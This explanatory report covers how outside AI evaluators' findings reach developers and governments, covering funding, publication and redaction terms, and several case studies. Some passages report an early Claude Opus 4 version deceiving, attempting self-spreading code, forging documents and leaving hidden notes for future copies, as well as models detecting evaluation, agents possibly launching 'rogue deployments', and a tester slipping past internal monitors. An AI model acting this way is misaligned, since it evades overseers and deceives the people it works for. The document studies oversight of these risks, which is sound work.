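# How independent AI evaluation findings reach decision-makers, and how they are lost on the way

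## Who evaluates AI systems, who decides, and where a finding can be lost

An independent AI evaluation is a test of an AI system, or an examination of the company that builds it, by people outside that company. Most evaluators give a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes evaluations of what a model can do in fields like hacking and biology, of unwanted behaviour such as lying, and of the company's safety procedures.

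In one such test, in March 2026, a single staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic uses AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) in its own work, and the tester tried to get past some of the systems that monitor them for misbehavior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first "embedded" assessment of a leading developer's internal systems, one in which the outsider had access close to an employee's. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a bug that left part of the agents' activity unmonitored.

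In this case, METR was the evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. A finding is a conclusion plus the evidence for it, here the weaknesses and the record of how the tester got through. Anthropic's managers were decision-makers, people with the power to act on a finding. The channel was the route from the tester to the managers, including the rules about who could see the results and when.

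An evaluator's independence depends on who pays, who grants access and who controls publication. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say that evaluators should be able to use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power. They should also have the means to repeat tests and continue evaluating over time. Taking part in an evaluation requires much less. In a 2025 joint exercise of government institutes, Kenyan researchers built test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili, but no published record shows that they ran the models.

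### The evaluators and their money

METR studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Donations pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial".

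Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, its word for covertly pursuing goals their makers did not intend. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks clients to pay fair market value and rules out any fee that depends on the result. Apollo was once funded largely by philanthropy (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700). In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, with venture investors and a product arm that sells monitoring tools for AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy still supports some of its research.

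Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for testing and monitoring AI systems. Developers and governments also use these tools. Its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* is an appeal for donations. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what AI models can do in biology. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses in its public reports which arrangement applies.

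Two of the main evaluators are publicly funded government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute also donates to METR. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also tests models before release.

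Outside evaluation is a small part of AI testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards (documents that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards) and found that developers had done 68% of them in-house. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and their money came from a small set of sources. The count covers only what companies and funders disclose.

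The independence of these bodies depends on more than their funding. An evaluator that takes no company money still needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. A government institute isn't paid by developers, but it answers to ministers, who may have their own view of what the public should hear. An evaluator can also have other commercial ties to a developer. NPR noted that Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose in September 2026 for an embedded evaluation partnership, already had a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's products.

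### The people who can act

A developer's executives and board have the most direct power. They can delay a release, order a fix and a retest, or have the model refuse certain requests from the general public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

Regulators and ministers can investigate or set conditions where the law allows, and a legislature can change the law. Large customers can refuse to buy, a power that deserves more attention than it gets because a government department or a bank needs no new law to decline a contract. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. It comes from the International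 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government institutes that includes Britain and the United States.

Decision-makers need different things from the same finding, so one that arrives intact can still be useless to some of them. An engineer at the developer needs enough detail to reproduce a weakness. A legislator mostly needs to know whether the weakness is limited to one company, and a buyer wants to know whether it affects the version on sale.

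### Five stages

A finding can be lost at commissioning, access, drafting, release or response.

Commissioning is the decision to bring in an outside evaluator. Findings are lost at this stage when a test is never run, and these losses can't be counted because they leave no record. Developers mostly make the decision themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework promised outside evaluation only where the company deemed that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues worry that developers who choose case by case may invite reviewers when they expect good news, though they cite no instance of it. The law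 so far does little to limit this discretion. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, provides for a yearly outside audit of large developers, but the audit covers their compliance with the statute rather than any particular model. NPR's report that no law mandates third-party evaluation is therefore slightly too broad.

Access covers what the evaluator gets to see and for how long. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, SecureBio agreed to five business days of access and, by its own public account, got four. Under the voluntary standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. This kind of loss is easy to miss because the resulting report may be accurate about everything it covers.

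More days of access would not always help evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite a training run of OpenAI's o3 model during which the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators who test only the finished version cannot see that rise. When METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the company extended their stay from the planned two days to six, but they still could not query the model involved.

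A finding can be lost in drafting when the written conclusion is weaker or vaguer than the evidence. Evaluators may soften a conclusion because they hope for more work from the client, have friends on its staff, or fear a lawsuit. A draft can also lose a finding by leaving out its limits. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), tells evaluators to describe test conditions well enough for readers to judge how far the result applies. This matters because, as Brundage and colleagues show, a company may run many versions of its models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. A favourable report on the flagship model can be true and still mislead readers who take it as a verdict on the company.

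The terms of release determine who sees a report, when, and with which passages removed. A developer may hold a publication veto, which lets it stop a report, or a right of redaction, which lets it remove particular passages. Delaying a report until after the product has shipped can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information. Some system cards did not name the outside evaluators. Terms vary, and some evaluators insist on better ones. SecureBio, for example, does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable, and it says whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

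At the response stage, a finding is lost when the report reaches the right people but they don't act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts from developers, evaluators, universities and civil society, who said that evaluations might not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions. The sample is small and the interviews date from early 2024, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it is now. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer make a senior employee accountable for its response and publish a follow-up on which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

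### How the losses multiply

Modest losses at each stage add up to a large one. Suppose 80% of the findings that reach each stage survive it, a figure invented for illustration. Only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would survive all five stages.

Assuming the same rate for every finding is unrealistic, though, because people have less reason to obstruct good news. The table adds two more invented cases, one for findings the developer likes and one for findings it does not.

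| Findings left out of 100 (invented numbers) | All alike (0.8 per stage) | Welcome (0.95 per stage) | Unwelcome (0.65 per stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After commissioning | 80 | 95 | 65 |
| After access | 64 | 90 | 42 |
| After drafting | 51 | 86 | 27 |
| After release | 41 | 81 | 18 |
| After response | 33 | 77 | 12 |

If evaluators start with equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome findings, about 87% of the findings that get through are welcome. A minister who carefully reads every report that arrives will still come away with an overly favorable picture, even if every sentence in those reports is true.

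In the first column, a reform that ended all loss at release and changed nothing else would raise the total from 33 findings in 100 to 41. Raising the probability at every stage from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it to 59. But if one stage had a probability of 0.2 and the others stayed at 0.8, only 8 findings in 100 would get through, and raising that stage to 0.8 would quadruple the number. The value of a reform therefore depends heavily on where the worst loss is, and the real probabilities are unknown.

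A second channel also helps. Suppose the evaluator may report to a regulator as well as to the developer, and the two routes share commissioning and access but fail independently after that. Then 49 findings in 100 reach at least one of them. In practice, the routes would probably fail together more often than independent failure would imply, because an evaluator who softens a conclusion for one reader is likely to soften it for the other.

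### Suppressed, softened or rejected

This arithmetic makes sense only if a finding "survives" the response stage whenever the decision-maker considers it on its merits, whether or not they agree with it.

A report is suppressed when someone stops it, or cuts out the part that mattered, before it reaches the person who could act. It is softened when it arrives with a conclusion weaker than its evidence. It is rejected when the decision-maker reads the intact report and has reasons for deciding against it. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart, because the product can ship on schedule in all three.

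Some rejections of findings are correct, because evaluators get things wrong. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to ensure results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. This is harder still when models detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose output during evaluations included speculation about being evaluated. When a model behaves well under those conditions, a sceptic can fairly question whether it would behave as well elsewhere. It can also be fair to object that an artificial scenario provoked bad behaviour that real users would never see. But a developer may raise either objection to evade a valid finding.

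Collections of historical cases can mislead because people remember ignored warnings that came true, while warnings that a manager read, doubted and rightly set aside leave few traces. A collection that leaves out these rightly rejected warnings makes every rejection look like a mistake.

Not every unpublished finding has been suppressed. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. SecureBio withholds biological details that could help someone do harm. Fairly ordinary documents can help show what happened to a finding. In a redaction statement, the evaluator says whether text was missing and whether the conclusions depended on it, which helps to expose suppression. Comparing an early draft with the final version can show softening. A written reply from the decision-maker, with reasons,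 lets others judge a rejection.

The evidence is uneven on which losses are common and which remedies work. Evaluators' published terms and the disputes of the past few years concern AI directly, but they are few and recent. Formal theory predicts when people will hold back bad news. Field experiments in other industries measure the effect of changing who pays an inspector or who sees the results. Records of old disasters and long-running inspectorates cover longer periods, but under different conditions. Statutes show what the rules allow, and surveys of staff who disagreed show whether people dare to use those rules.

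## What AI evaluators are allowed to publish

Most contracts between AI developers and outside evaluators are not public. Outsiders know about control over publication only from a few published terms, evaluators' notes on their own reports, and people who talk to journalists. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with testers. The terms of one of those agreements are themselves confidential under the agreement.

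### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI published those excerpts in November 2025 with an explanation of how it works with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. It offers every tester compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the result.

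The contract language gives OpenAI more power than the explanation suggests. Testers may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential without advance permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. The quoted text sets no limit on the grounds for refusing approval, so OpenAI could veto publication because a result looked bad, although in practice it might refuse only over secrets and errors.

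Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and any work a tester produces by using them, so findings about an unreleased model are confidential from the start. Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on versions that the general public can use, but a mid-training snapshot stays confidential if OpenAI never releases it. A tester who saw a trend during training, like the rise in o3's remarks about being tested, would therefore need permission to publish it even after the finished model was publicly available.

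Under one excerpt, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but those covering trade secrets continue. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. It has no exception for disclosures that a tester makes only because they think a regulator should know. The excerpts use different names for the parties and probably come from more than one agreement, so a given tester may have only some of these rights.

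OpenAI points to reports that testers published with its approval, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1, but these don't show whether it ever refused approval. Its handling of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, is better evidence of openness. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its risk experiments, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

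### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private talks that followed told Reuters that as recently as October 5 both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

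The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, in terms much like those OpenAI had published.

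Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

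Neither company flatly denied the account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI did not rule out approval over parts of a text, though what it described was milder than its 2025 terms. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but one also reported that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

### Anthropic's three tiers

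Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see much of this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Reuters reported that Anthropic places evaluators in three tiers, which determine how freely they can publish. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier receive more information and need no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. The top tier has publication rights similar to the middle tier's and adds access close to an employee's. METR is on the top tier, and six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space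 and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld text.

Reports differ on how access to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model) is restricted. In the account above, these subjects are off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, lists them as grounds for redaction, and mentions only "certain" details of architecture. If METR can read the material but not publish it, METR can still tell readers whether it affects the conclusions, which otherwise only Anthropic could do.

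SecureBio is on the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The requirement that Anthropic approve what it publishes is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rule against redacting unfavourable results. It is reasonable to check a newcomer's work, since someone unfamiliar with a company's systems will make more mistakes, but a right to comment would catch those mistakes without giving Anthropic a veto. Anthropic has also said it will consider wider access and publication rights for SecureBio once the review is finished, so SecureBio has to criticise the company that will decide whether to grant them.

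Under an older arrangement, METR worked unpaid on its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### OpenAI's embedded pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists the company's embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has separate terms.

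Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has the fullest published terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. The conditions, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

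Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company control over the publication of facts that Apollo can learn only from employees.

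Apollo may not hear many such facts. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

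The other assessors have narrower assignments. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and examines OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their makers intend. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose) among the relevant behaviours. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

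Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive". The first phase covers misbehaviour in one large training run, whereas METR had envisaged a broad survey.

### METR's redaction statements

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, opens with a one-sentence redaction statement saying that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from what the report notes. If they had removed something important, METR would have issued a "qualified" statement.

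The value of a statement like this depends on how much of the missing text the evaluator has seen. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, and METR's review discussed the redactions for the public version. METR also left a clearer record than most evaluations do. It wrote two reviews, for drafts dated February 11 and March 3, published both with an account of the differences between them, and promised to publish an update if later changes materially affected its opinion.

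But evidence can be missing without a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger that AI could speed up its own development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions there, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had summarised the results, so there was no passage to redact, and counting redactions would have made the report seem more open than it was. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the underlying evidence.

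METR also restricts what its staff say. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, staff may comment on AI developers only from public information and should avoid sweeping judgements about them outside official communications. Confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a possible leak, because listeners could work out by elimination which models it can access. These rules make developers more willing to share secrets, but they also rule out informal remarks to journalists and officials, which would otherwise be a second channel for findings.

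### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

The *Frontier Risk Report* attempted to assess a whole industry at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text the models write before they answer. They also supplied unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust.

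METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier deals. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

METR also let any company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then withdraw. The public report names four participants, but because withdrawals were silent, readers can't tell whether other companies started and left. There is no evidence that any did. If companies with bad private reports were the most likely to leave, the published findings would be too favourable, however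 honestly METR reported on the companies that remained.

METR openly says that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it did not mark the cuts when companies removed some interesting supporting detail. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged similar pressures in their report on the Hugging Face incident that summer.

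Some of these choices are ordinary good editing, since an evaluator should drop a claim it can't defend. But METR might have judged the same claim differently if it hadn't needed the companies to cooperate again, and it has no way to find out. METR stands by its conclusions. Voluntary participation was also the only option, and stricter terms might have led to a report on two companies or no report at all.

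The main pressure on evaluators is probably the risk that a developer won't invite them to test its next model, rather than money. METR takes no payment for evaluations, and it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models that anyone could download and test without permission, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of Qwen).

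### What evaluators have asked for

METR set out its own terms on October 14, 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to let it interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on its access. For independent experiments, it wanted access to code and computing infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It offered to investigate whether models misbehave, whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

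An open letter from a wider group had appeared a month earlier. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 100 signatories at publication and over 200 by mid-October, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
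- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to reach the company's board promptly and without a filter. Redaction should be temporary and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
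- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators, through lawsuits for example, and evaluators should have funding that survives an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including frank one-to-one conversations, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the letter's conditions on editorial control, but its lowest tier does not, and neither does OpenAI's rule on conversations with employees. The letter's term "critical" intellectual property could cover a great deal, and the signatories propose no referee to decide what qualifies and no maximum length for a redaction.

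The signatories recommend AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, as an example of suitable terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the Forum's twelve member organisations are close to the industry through donors and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't remove the lure of future access. The last point is the most serious because METR's account of its own report supports it. Many of the signatories come from universities, and the ties Bak-Coleman describes are a good reason to check evaluators' work but not to give developers more control over it.

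Readers also need to know how deeply an evaluator looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The levels would help readers interpret a redaction statement, because "Nothing important was removed" means much more from an evaluator who could search the company's systems than from one who saw only what the company chose to show.

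### What government institutes publish

Government institutes publish only some of their results. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Testers also got around its safeguards and obtained answers that should have been blocked. Anthropic welcomed the report, which was easier because other developers' models had the same weakness.

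Under the general approach it set out in February 2024, the UK institute publishes selected parts of its results and withholds anything proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests. Developers have to see more than the public does in order to fix the problems that the institutes find before release.

The institutes decide what to publish, but both belong to government departments, the British one to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the American one to the Department of Commerce. A minister or secretary can therefore learn of a result that the public never sees. Developers also have some influence, because the American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary when the government announced them, so a company unhappy with publication could stop cooperating. Outsiders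 cannot count the results that went only to a developer or a minister.

### The terms compared

"Not published" in the table means that the available terms don't settle the point.

| Arrangement | Who commissions | Who pays | Who may veto | Who may redact | May the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 terms | OpenAI | OpenAI offers; some testers decline | OpenAI | OpenAI, through its approval right | Not published in 2025; OpenAI said in 2026 that evaluators can disclose major ones |
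| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI | Not published | No general veto published; OpenAI can block claims that rest only on staff conversations | OpenAI may request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with the effect on conclusions |
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Not published | Anthropic | Anthropic, through its approval right | Not published |
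| Anthropic's middle tier | Anthropic | Not published | Nobody | Anthropic | Yes, and may challenge them |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | Anthropic | METR, from donations | Nobody, for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic, within narrow definitions | Yes, and may challenge them |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR, with the companies' consent | METR, from donations | Nobody, but a company could leave silently | Each company, for its own information | Yes; METR noted only those important to its conclusions |
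| UK and US institutes | The institute, with the developer's consent for unreleased models | Taxpayers | The government | The institute; developers' rights not published | Not published |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter (a proposal) | The developer | A source that survives bad findings | Nobody | The developer, for a limited time and on listed grounds | Yes |

### The argument over redaction

The first reason to redact an evaluation report is to prevent misuse. A report that explains exactly how a model helped with a dangerous biological procedure could help someone carry it out, and a description of an unpatched hole in a monitoring system could help an attacker. Few people dispute this. The risk justifies removing the details that could help someone cause harm, but hardly ever the conclusion, and it no longer justifies withholding details of a security hole once the company has fixed it.

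Trade secrets are a harder case. A developer that expects evaluators to publish its methods will show them less, so some secrecy may improve access. There is also a safety argument for secrecy, since details of how one company trains its models could help its rivals build powerful systems sooner. But outsiders often need the same information to judge the risk, and a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, yet it is hard to see how anyone could assess the acceleration of AI research without it.

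In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face report but writes here in a personal capacity. Cotra's reason is that the science is immature. An auditor can certify that a company meets a standard when a standard exists, but there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. An evaluator's overall verdict is therefore mostly judgement, and Cotra thinks readers should be able to form their own.

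She expects three benefits. Companies would learn enough about one another's safety practices to copy and test them, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Outsiders could also evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one unnoticed.

The first benefit conflicts with the worry about rivals, because a report detailed enough to copy a safety method may also reveal how the company trains its models. Cotra accepts that redactions for intellectual property will keep transparency imperfect, and the Hugging Face report included a methods appendix but not the investigators' prompts or code. Her argument is strongest against redacting the evidence behind a disputed conclusion. Readers of a redaction statement have to trust the evaluator's judgement about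 what was important, and she wants them to be able to check that judgement.

As an alternative to publication, Brundage and colleagues propose letting a trusted group read everything. This protects secrets and still gets the findings to people with power, but it works only if those people ask for them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic redacted an incident from one of its risk reports, although a review by its own model, Claude, had rated the incident important and publishable in some form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one when The Next Web published its article.

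## AI evaluations that contradicted a developer or a government

Anthropic was the developer in three of the five cases that follow, and OpenAI in one. In the fifth, a US government agency organised tests of AI products and did not share the results.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it acknowledged in the system card that the model sometimes behaved in worrying ways, but judged that this did not constitute a major new risk.

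The same document reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model for scheming and reached a much harsher verdict. When deception would help this version reach its goal, it deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it inside or outside the company. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading code, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

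Anthropic explained that the early version was too ready to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. Staff had accidentally left out some of the training data meant to prevent this. Anthropic's own testers had also noticed the problem, and the company said later training had largely fixed it.

Anthropic received Apollo's advice before the release, and the public could read it on release day. Customers got a later version than the one Apollo had warned about. Anthropic had also found the fault and might have fixed it without the advice, so the clearest effect of the advice was to inform the public.

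Publishing the advice was also less damaging to Anthropic than it might seem, because by then the company could say it had dealt with the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have published the same advice about the finished model. Readers had Apollo's verdict on the early version but only Anthropic's on the later one, so they had to take the company's word that the fix had worked. Apollo's warning about use inside the company was even harder to follow up, because outsiders can't see which versions a developer's staff are running.

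### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

By 2026 Anthropic was also publishing risk reports, which are arguments about how much danger its models pose. In one section of the February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

In a review published in May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Much of its criticism concerned an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

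The small sample probably mattered more than the miscount. If 20 randomly chosen employees in a hypothetical survey all said that a model cannot do a researcher's job, up to 14% of the whole staff could still think it can, at the usual 95% confidence level. Removing one miscounted answer would raise that limit only to about 15%. But the miscount made the actual survey look more reassuring than it was, and METR listed it as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

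METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, and that this acceleration could itself add to the danger.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. An executive who only wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect would have got the same answer from Anthropic's report and METR's review. The review mattered more for later models, because a weak argument that led to the right conclusion about one model may lead to the wrong one about a more capable model.

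METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. It published both reviews, with an appendix explaining how they differed, and recommended the original review, which covered the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the second review, readers could not have seen any faults that the revision had fixed.

Anthropic and the public both received the review, and the visible result was the planned revision. METR also recommended larger surveys with more finely graded answers, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

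### The speed of Anthropic's own research

The acceleration that METR had raised in May became the subject of a bigger dispute in the autumn. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

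Anthropic's position in August 2026 was that it had not reached the threshold. According to the summary of that month's risk report in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

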